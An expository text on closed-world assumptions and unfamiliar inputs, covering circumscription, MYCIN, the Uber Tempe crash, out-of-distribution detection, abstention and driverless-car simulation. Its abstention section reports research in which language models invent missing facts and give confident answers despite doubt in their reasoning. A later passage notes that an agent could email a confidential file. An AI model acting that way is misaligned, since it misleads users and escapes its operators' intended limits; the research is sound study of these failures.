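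Circumscription is McCarthy's method for letting a program ignore bridges and monsters that nobody has mentioned. The programmer writes that a boat can cross unless something prevents it. The program then conjectures that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. Let P(x) mean "x prevents the crossing", and let A(P) be the known facts about P. For any description Φ, circumscription adds the rule

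if A(Φ) is true and everything that fits Φ has P, then everything that has P fits Φ.

Suppose the only known fact is that a leak prevents the crossing, and let Φ(x) mean "x is the leak". The leak fits this description, as the known fact requires, and everything that fits it prevents the crossing. The program therefore concludes that the leak is the only obstacle. If the facts included no obstacle, Φ could be a description that nothing fits, and the program would conclude that nothing prevents the crossing.

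If someone then reports a missing oar, the program has to withdraw its conclusion. In ordinary logic, new premises never cancel an old conclusion, so McCarthy calls circumscription a rule of conjecture. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a 1984 lecture, he explains its advantage over Reiter's simpler rule. Both allow a database to omit the fact that camels can't fly. Circumscription also handles general rules with exceptions, such as penguins among birds, and lets people add exceptions later without rewriting the rule.

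Circumscription lets a program act on an incomplete list of obstacles and change its plan when it learns new facts. This is useful only if the program learns about the oar before the boat leaves the bank.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

The main example in McCarthy's 1984 lecture, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, is MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked questions about a patient and recommended antibiotics. According to McCarthy, when used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists.

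MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. If a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks ended. *Common Sense Knowledge* explains that the damaged intestines lose fluids while the antibiotic is working. MYCIN had no description of what happens to a patient during treatment, so it could not predict this fluid loss or answer questions about the likely effects of penicillin.

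MYCIN responded differently to the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, which scientists came to understand only after the program was finished. If a doctor typed the name of a bacterium that wasn't on its list, the program rejected it with the message "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful, but the doctor at least knew to look elsewhere, whereas the prescription for cholera looked like any other. MYCIN could check a name against its list, but it had no similar way to detect that its rules left out a process in the patient's body.

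Intestinal infections were outside MYCIN's purpose, and McCarthy expected a doctor to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment too. The example shows that the program could not recognise cases outside its purpose and depended on the doctor to do so. It is weak evidence of how well MYCIN did its intended job.

### Probabilities that must add up to one

A program could treat an unmentioned bridge as unlikely, but someone has to decide what the possibilities are before assigning probabilities to them. McCarthy objected that people usually picture the normal situation before they consider bridges or sea monsters, let alone estimate how likely they are.

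In a standard classifier, the designers make this decision when they choose the classes. The network computes a score s for each class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of class i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₖ))

The k probabilities always add up to one. Suppose the classes are vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian, and an object gets scores of 3, 0 and 0. The probabilities are about 91, 4.5 and 4.5 per cent. If another object gets −7, −10 and −10, the probabilities are the same, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. The lower scores might have indicated that the second object fits none of the classes well, but the formula discards that information.

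Adding a class called "other" does not fully solve this problem, because the network has to learn that class from examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything outside the listed classes.

Open-set recognition is the task of assigning familiar inputs to known classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalised it in 2013 with a measure called open-space risk. This is roughly the share of possible inputs assigned to a known class that lie far from any training example of that class.

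This share can be large, as it is for the learned alarm described earlier, which rings whenever twice the rate of climb exceeds three times the strength of the echo. Suppose both readings can run from 0 to 100, but every missile in a larger training set had a climb rate between 20 and 30 and an echo strength between 0 and 10. On a graph of the two readings, the missiles occupy 100 square units, while the alarm rings over about 3,333. The open-space risk is therefore about 97 per cent. If the alarm rang only for climb rates between 19 and 31 and echo strengths up to 12, it would cover 144 square units and the risk would be about 31 per cent.

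With the smaller area, however, the alarm would not sound for a new missile with a climb rate of 40. Scheirer and colleagues therefore proposed balancing open-space risk against errors on the training examples. Their measure of open-space risk counts possible inputs regardless of how often they occur, which makes sense when nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

### Searching for confident mistakes

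An unknown unknown is a case that the designers did not list and that the system gets wrong with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. It may learn to rely on colour and then confidently label a white dog as a cat. An "other" class would not prevent this mistake, because the designers did list dogs but overlooked white ones.

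Engineers often improve a classifier by asking people to label the pictures it is least confident about. This would miss the white dogs. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost instead paid workers to find cases that the classifier gets wrong, and paid more when the classifier was confidently wrong than when it was narrowly wrong. The workers could also submit examples that were missing from the training data.

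Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a program that searches an existing collection for a classifier's confident mistakes by putting a limited number of questions to a person who knows the right answers. The program takes all the items that the classifier has confidently assigned to one class and groups them by similar features and confidence scores. It checks one random item from each group, then repeatedly checks an item from the group with the highest total. The total is the group's average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for groups checked less often. The reward for each check is one point if it finds a confident mistake and zero otherwise, minus a penalty for asking. The calculation gives recent results more weight, because each mistake found leaves fewer in the group.

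Suppose the classifier has confidently labelled 1,000 pictures as cats, and 50 of them are white dogs. Checking 100 pictures at random would find about five of the dogs. But if the pictures fall into ten groups of 100 and all the dogs are in one group, a search that checked one picture from each group and then 90 more from the group with the dogs would find about 45. A real search would find fewer, because it would need some of those 90 checks to work out which group had the dogs.

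According to Lakkaraju and colleagues, the search has this advantage only if the mistakes are concentrated in particular groups and the recorded features distinguish those groups. Otherwise it will do no better than random checking. The search also can't find a white dog unless the collection contains one, whereas a paid worker could go out and photograph one. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two methods by approximating the classifier's confident decisions with simple rules, which might include "white animals are cats", and challenging workers to find exceptions.

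If such a search stops finding mistakes, engineers might conclude that none are left. This inference uses Reiter's rule again, and it is justified only if the search covered every kind of case that could occur.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat at the wheel of the car, a modified Volvo, to supervise the computer driving it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, obtained the software's records.

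The automated driving software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicyclist, a pedestrian or "other". It predicted the object's path from the positions it had recorded and a typical goal for that label, such as continuing along a lane. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels the software gave to the woman the vehicle hit and to her bicycle.

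| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
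| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even for pedestrians, the designers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, although the software might have predicted such a path from a person's movement if the label had stayed the same.

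The designers included the label "other" for objects not on their list. But the software gave these objects no goal and treated them as stationary, so it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Its assumptions about motion therefore did not cover unlisted objects that were moving.

The delay left the car too little room to stop. At about 45 miles an hour, and within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed roughly 42 metres. It was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the label first changed to "bicycle", and about 22 metres away when the software detected the danger. The software then held back from braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After that, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard if it could no longer avoid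 the collision.

The incomplete design was only one of several causes of the collision. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the agency thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, among other factors. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

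The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators had occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk, and their training covered such pedestrians. As with the moon echoes measured at Millstone, people on the project knew this happened, but the design left it out.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that it labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. These results come from Uber and reflect other changes too. But keeping the positions is a sensible remedy that doesn't require a longer list of labels, because something that has been moving across a road will probably keep moving, whatever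 its label.

### The lists around a language model

Large language models have no fixed list of classes for the objects they describe. A model chooses each piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, with probabilities that add up to one, but it can combine the pieces into almost any phrase, including "a woman pushing a bicycle" or "I don't know what this is". A model can also come up with possibilities nobody listed for it, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

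The software around a model can assume a complete list of possibilities even when the model does not. Suppose engineers ask a model to label each object on a road as "vehicle", "bicycle", "pedestrian" or "other", and a second program uses the label to predict the object's path. Even if the model can recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, the second program will receive only one of the four words. Scoring programs can have the same fault, like the hidden test in SWE-bench Verified that accepted only one function name.

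A similar problem affects models that can act, for example by running commands on a company's computers. If engineers forbid a list of commands and allow all others, they assume the list includes every harmful command, and a single omission could let one through. Permitting only listed commands is also a closed-world rule, but its mistakes are safer and easier to notice, because an omission blocks a harmless command and a user will probably complain.

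Even a list of permitted commands may be unsafe in circumstances that the engineers who wrote it didn't consider. Reading a file and sending an email may each be harmless, but a model that can do both could send a confidential file to a stranger. The engineers could add a rule against this, but they can't list every condition that must hold for sending an email to be safe, which is an instance of McCarthy's qualification problem.

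## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

Engineers who can't complete a list of possibilities can try to make the system detect inputs that fall outside it. MYCIN did this simply, by rejecting the names of bacteria that were not on its list. A classifier of pictures or radar tracks has no names to look up, so it needs some measure of how unfamiliar an input is. An input is out-of-distribution if the training distribution did not contain inputs of its kind or almost never produced them. Out-of-distribution detection, which open-set recognition also relies on, scores each input's unfamiliarity and rejects inputs whose score passes a threshold. The system can then call a person or decline to answer.

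### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the classifier's highest class probability. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, reasoning that this probability will be lower when none of the classes fits the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this baseline still performs about as well as more elaborate scores.

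As described earlier, it can't distinguish a road object with scores of 3, 0 and 0 from one with scores of −7, −10 and −10, because their class probabilities are the same. The energy score keeps the information that those probabilities discard:

energy = −ln(e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₖ))

The first object has an energy of −3.1 and the second has an energy of 6.9. Higher energy means a less familiar input, so a system with a threshold of 0 would accept the first and reject the second.

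Energy fails to flag an unfamiliar input that gets a high score. The learned missile alarm is equivalent to a classifier with two scores, the weighted sum for "missile" and 0 for "harmless". The missile in its training set had a sum of 3, which gives an energy of about −3. A track with ten times that missile's rate of climb had a sum of 57, so its energy is −57. By this measure, the strange track is far more familiar than the training missile.

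Both scores depend on how sure the classifier is of its answer, and it can be unsure about an ordinary input. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier may divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues tried to distinguish such photographs from pictures of objects outside ImageNet's classes. The AUC, the measure Zech and colleagues used for X-rays, was only about 0.6, not much better than guessing.

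Unfamiliar inputs can also get confident answers. Li and colleagues tested scores of this type on 14 image classifiers, using thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar photographs. On average, the same thresholds also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar pictures. The scores were about as good as guessing at detecting pictures of striped textures.

They found the same problem with a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Detectors using the scores were almost useless on two other collections of sentences, missing more than 95 per cent of the unfamiliar examples in one and more than 92 per cent in the other. But one of these collections sets the same task with different sentences, so a user might want the model to answer anyway.

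### Distance from the training examples

Before its last layer computes the class scores, a neural network turns a picture into a long series of numbers called features. A detector can measure how far these are from the average features of each class and reject the picture if even the nearest class is too far away. If the features vary independently, a common measure is

distance² = ((f₁ − m₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((fₙ − mₙ)/σₙ)²

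where f is a feature of the new picture, m is the class average and σ is the usual spread of that feature. The full version, called the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for features that vary together.

This distance can detect unfamiliar inputs only if their features differ from those of familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then used the distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had learned what distinguishes a cat from a truck, and dogs shared most of those features with cats.

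Even when one feature distinguishes an unfamiliar input, random variation in the others can make the input harder to detect. Suppose an unfamiliar input differs from a class in only one feature, by three times the usual spread. A detector that measured only this feature would have an AUC of 0.97. If the detector instead added up the distances for 100 features, random variation in the other 99 would reduce the AUC to about 0.67.

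Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the unfamiliar pictures themselves to choose the most useful combinations of features. This raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the features that were best for detecting one collection made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose the best features without knowing what they want to detect.

### Density under a generative model

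A generative model learns how probable inputs are rather than how to classify them. This seems better suited to recognising unfamiliar inputs, because a detector can reject any input to which the model assigns a low probability density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that likelihood can fail badly as a test for unfamiliar inputs. They trained several types of generative model on pictures of common objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. The models then gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to pictures of the objects. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the same happens with other pairs of image collections, particularly when the new pictures are simpler than the training pictures.

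Unfamiliar data can have a high likelihood. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, with a 90 per cent chance of heads on each toss. The most likely sequence is 1,000 heads, but the chance of getting it is less than one in 10^45. Almost every real sequence has about 900 heads, because there are vastly more such sequences, even though each is much less likely than 1,000 heads.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested this explanation for the house numbers. They proposed a test that compares the likelihood of new inputs with the usual range for familiar data, so that an unusually high likelihood also counts as a warning. It detected the unfamiliar pictures in several of the difficult cases, but such a test can miss strange inputs whose likelihood happens to be normal. For example,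 900 heads followed by 100 tails has exactly the likelihood of a typical record, although anyone who saw it would suspect that something had happened to the coin.

### What a detector would need to know

Li and colleagues argue that all these methods answer the wrong question. A classifier's probabilities show which of the known classes fits best, and a distance shows whether the features are unusual. A density shows how common an input is among familiar data. To judge whether an input came from somewhere else, a detector needs the ratio

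p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

The training data give no information about the top half.

In their simplest example, familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar readings follow the same curve centred on 2. A detector based on a perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUC is about 0.86. A detector that gives higher readings a higher score for unfamiliarity has an AUC of 0.92. Engineers would have to know that unfamiliar readings tend to be higher in order to prefer the second detector.

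Training a network on examples of unfamiliar inputs could help it recognise others. Li and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures into keyboards, porcupines and everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. It put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines. A related method trains the network to give uncertain answers for a large collection of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection of unfamiliar inputs on most tests, but reduced accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10 per cent.

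Larger networks trained on more pictures detect unfamiliar inputs better, but progress on the hardest cases was very slow. Li and colleagues took features from their largest network, which was trained on pictures from across the internet, and used them to train a separate classifier to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar pictures. Even with examples of both kinds, the classifier's AUC stayed below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, but their classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might have reduced it.

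Their argument is strongest against detectors meant to catch every kind of novelty. Users may care more about whether the answer is right than about where the input came from. If a classifier works well on X-rays from a new hospital, rejecting them would make it less useful. Li and colleagues accept this and recommend that engineers decide whether a system should handle a particular change or report it.

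*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) identifies a condition that must hold for a detector to be able to learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and proves that learning is impossible in several settings where it fails. The obstacle resembles the earlier one for domain adaptation. Two radar stations with identical recordings of familiar objects would get the same detector. If new objects gave readings outside the recorded range at one station and inside it at the other, a detector that worked well at the first would miss them at the second.

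Fang adds that the conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and identifies practical settings where learning is possible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also considered the earlier theory too pessimistic. Some of the negative results become positive if the number of examples needed can vary from case to case, rather than having one limit for all cases. This is a weaker guarantee for engineers, who may not know which case they are in and so can't tell when they have enough examples.

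### Rare inputs and false alarms

As with missile warnings, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones, which is far better than the average in the ImageNet tests. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a million inputs give the following results.

| | Novel | Familiar | Total |
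|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 familiar inputs while still catching 95 per cent of the novel ones.

Engineers can sometimes estimate how often novel inputs will occur. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of examples whose kind appeared exactly once to estimate the probability that the next example will be of a new kind. If 10 of 10,000 recorded tracks came from kinds of object that appeared only once, the next track has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from a new kind of object. But the method assumes that the next track comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones,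 so it can't allow for a change such as moonrise.

### When to answer

A system that can decline needs a rule for doing so. Chow's rule, from 1970, compares the cost of declining with the cost of a mistake. Let a mistake cost 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention d. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should answer only if

p > 1 − d

If declining to answer is a tenth as bad as answering wrongly, the system should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

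Suppose a classifier has a 99 per cent chance of being right on each of 700 inputs and a 60 per cent chance on each of another 300. If it answers them all, it will make about 7 mistakes in the first group and 120 in the second. With a loss of 1 for each mistake and 0.1 for each input declined, the total loss is about 127. Under Chow's rule it would decline the second group, and the loss would fall to about 7 + 300 × 0.1 = 37.

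The benefit of abstaining depends on correct probabilities. The US Air Force's target-recognition program was right about 25 per cent of the time when its confidence was 90 per cent. If the penalty for abstaining were slightly more than a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, Chow's rule would make such a program answer every time, and its average penalty per answer would be 0.75 of the penalty for a mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly cautions that a related scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model estimates its chance of success accurately.

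Engineers can use a risk-coverage curve to check whether a system's confidence is useful for deciding which inputs to answer. They sort test inputs by confidence, from highest to lowest, and gradually lower the threshold for answering. At each step, they plot risk, the error rate among the answered inputs, against coverage, the share of inputs answered.

| Coverage | Risk on familiar data | Risk on new data |
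|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 30% |
| 80% | 3% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 30% |

On the familiar data, declining the fifth of inputs on which the system is least confident reduces the error rate from 10 to 3 per cent. On the new data, confident answers are as likely to be wrong as any others, so declining inputs reduces the number of mistakes but leaves the error rate among the remaining answers at 30 per cent. An engineer who chose the threshold using only the familiar data would wrongly expect an error rate of 3 per cent on the new data too.

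### Conformal prediction

Instead of declining, a system can list every answer that remains plausible. Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and others developed, builds the list so that it contains the right answer with a chosen probability.

Suppose engineers want a classifier to produce a list of classes that includes the right one 90 per cent of the time, and they have 99 labelled examples that they did not use in training. For each example, they subtract the classifier's probability for the right class from 1, so a higher number means a worse prediction. They sort these numbers and take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.8. For a new input, the system then lists every class with a probability of at least 0.2. If the classifier gives an object a probability of 0.5 for vehicle, 0.45 for bicycle and 0.05 for pedestrian, the list is "vehicle or bicycle", and a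 car could slow down for either.

The proof requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 old examples and the new one is equally probable. Cards from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, since each card drawn affects which ones remain. If the examples are exchangeable, then when all 100 numbers are sorted, the new example's number is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places. The list contains the right class whenever that number is in one of the first 90 places, so the probability is 90 per cent (or slightly more if there are ties).

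The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, but a worse classifier produces longer lists. The guarantee fails if the new example comes from a different distribution, because its number may then be likely to take one of the last places. It also holds only on average. If a tenth of all tracks arrive during an aurora, the lists could be wrong for all of those tracks and no others.

Engineers can apply the same reasoning to a detector. If it flags an input only when that input seems less familiar than at least 95 of the 99 old examples, it will wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of familiar inputs. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch any novel inputs.

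### Language models that should say "I don't know"

Language models write free text, so they can decline to answer without a separate detector. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or ask about facts that may have changed since the model was trained.

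Abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions to almost none on another about medical cases. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights did about equally well on average. Training in chain-of-thought reasoning reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average in the two models that the team compared with their earlier versions. Abstention fell even on mathematical problems from which the team had deleted necessary facts, and the models often invented those facts. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that such models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't.

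Another language model classified each answer as an abstention or not, and it was right in 88 per cent of the cases that people checked. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but classification errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect of reasoning training.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even though the guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. In one family of models with published intermediate versions, abstention fell after the training stage that rewarded correct answers to checkable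 problems.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right is more than t. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. It therefore scores 10 points less than a right answer, while an abstention scores 1 point less, which is the same ratio as in the example of Chow's rule.

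*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested four leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI on 4,326 factual questions, with a stated penalty for wrong answers. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But when a mistake lost 3 or 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

They also tested a remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers differ. This reduced accuracy under ordinary scoring, which would discourage developers from using it, but it improved every model's score when the scoring rule was stated in the question. The check works best against random guesses, because a model that has learned a false regularity may give the same wrong answer twice.

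A model can abstain more often without following the confidence threshold it was given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 75 per cent, telling a model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although it should have increased it. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

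Moon then applied the threshold outside the model, using confidence scores adjusted to match the model's actual accuracy. This method of deciding when to abstain itself failed under distribution shift. When he made the adjustment on one collection of questions and used it on another, the results at the 75 per cent threshold were worse than those from the "I abstain" instruction.

Several other tests in 2026 show that the problem continues in newer models and other tasks:

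- *DeclineCraft* (2026) gave ten models documents to consult. They correctly abstained on 50.9 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and on 57.4 per cent when the questions came without a description of a player's situation. A test with bare questions would therefore make the models seem more cautious than they are.
- *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions for robots. They abstained in 41.3 per cent of cases when an instruction mentioned a missing object, but in only 2.6 per cent when it was unclear which object the instruction meant. In OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning reduced abstention.
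- *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 models that can take actions know both when to act and when not to. The best got 74.7 per cent even under a lenient scoring rule that gave full credit to models that did nothing and didn't explain why.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models abstain less well than the models they were derived from. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proposes that a model stop partway through its reasoning and abstain whenever the expected reward for continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. The paper proves that this rule never does worse than always continuing, but the proof uses the true expected reward, which engineers can only estimate.

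### Whether a detector only moves the problem

Each of these detectors relies on a description of familiar inputs, such as a set of features or a density, and an unfamiliar input may fit that description. At Thule, no detector could have rejected the moon's apparent distance without also rejecting real missiles. The captain turned off the transmitter in one sector, which gave him information that no score computed from the original reading could have provided.

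Building a detector is still easier than listing everything in the sky. If the radar had measured true distances, a detector could have rejected everything beyond 4,800 kilometres. The engineers would only have needed to describe the missiles they wanted to detect, and to measure something that distinguished them from other objects.

Sometimes the right answer changes while the input stays the same. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid inventing facts by using a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. But if the list included the question of who governs a country, the program would keep giving the old name after a new leader was elected. Because the question would still be on the list, the program could not detect the error without outside information.

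Declining to answer also has to be safe. Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed penalty, which is reasonable when a person can look at a rejected photograph the next day. A car at 45 miles an hour can't wait for someone to identify an object in the road. If a missile alarm abstained, officers would have only a few minutes to make the decision themselves. The detector in the earlier calculation would also give those officers more than 50 false warnings of unfamiliar inputs for every real one.

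## Testing in simulation and in staged environments

A driverless car can't stop and wait for advice whenever its software meets something unfamiliar, so its maker needs evidence that it will usually act safely without help. The obvious way to get this evidence is to drive. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far the cars would have to go. Let R be the probability of completing a mile without a death, and C the level of confidence required. The number of miles that the cars must drive without a death is then

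n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to assess the injury rate.

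The formula treats every mile as equally risky. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list in December 2025, accepts that this is normally wrong but defends such calculations because they can show that a claim would be too optimistic even in the best conditions. It also objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything engineers knew about the car before it drove. Suppose earlier tests justify an 80 per cent belief that the car's death rate is a fifth of the human rate, and a 20 per cent belief that it is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the belief in the lower rate should rise to about 97 per cent. However, the shorter distance is enough only if the earlier tests justified the 80 per cent belief.

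Software updates make it harder to defend the assumption that all miles are equal. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, programs its cars to avoid blocking buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, calculated that they were in its way, and set off again. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the cars had not behaved like this under earlier releases. The miles they had driven before August were therefore poor evidence about this risk, but a company that restarted its count with every release would never reach 275 million miles.

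### What a simulator contains

A simulator can put a new release through the same situations overnight, and it can concentrate on the dangerous ones. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 100,000 miles. Engineers simulate 10,000 of these encounters, and their car crashes in 20. The estimated rate of such crashes is

1/100,000 × 20/10,000 = 2 per 100 million miles

Real cars would have to drive a billion miles to have as many encounters. But the engineers still need road data to know how often other cars cut in, and the 20 crashes mean little unless the simulated encounters resemble real ones. Whether they do depends on four parts of the simulator.

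The scenario source supplies the situations, which engineers may write by hand, generate from statistics or take from recorded drives. Any situation they leave out adds no crashes to the total, however dangerous it is. Combinations are easy to miss, since a list of 100 circumstances has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The fault with the school buses came from a combination of two rules that are each sensible, stopping for a school bus and not blocking a bus.

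The sensor model calculates what the cameras, radar and laser scanners would receive. Simulating realistic sensor data takes a lot of computing, so engineers can skip this part and give the driving software a correct list of the objects around it. In such a simulator, the woman whom the Uber car hit in Tempe would have kept one label, without the changes that delayed the braking.

The simulator's physics determines how the car moves. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the software can pass the test even if it would brake too late in a real car.

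The behaviour model controls the other road users. If simulated drivers always brake in time, a car that pulls out too close in front of them will never have an accident. Police officers are harder to model. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a Californian practice called a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The first time he saw one, he was confused but stayed behind the patrol cars. A programmer who had never heard of traffic breaks would probably not include them, and might model a patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle that others may overtake.

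### Measuring and narrowing the gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and in the world. Engineers can measure it by running the same test in both. Take braking, where the stopping distance at speed v is approximately

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. Suppose the simulator uses a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, but the real car needs longer to stop on a test track. The track results imply a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of about 7.1 metres per second squared. Choosing the simulator's numbers to match such measurements is called system identification.

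| Speed | Original simulator | Track | Fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 29 m | 34 m | 34 m |
| 30 m/s | 62.3 m | not tested | 72 m |

The fitted simulator adds almost ten metres to the stopping distance at the untested speed. But if the track was dry, the fit doesn't show how the car would brake in rain. With a deceleration of 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car would need about 122 metres to stop. The engineers have to consider water before they can measure its effect, as the designers of the Airbus braking logic should have done before the accident at Warsaw.

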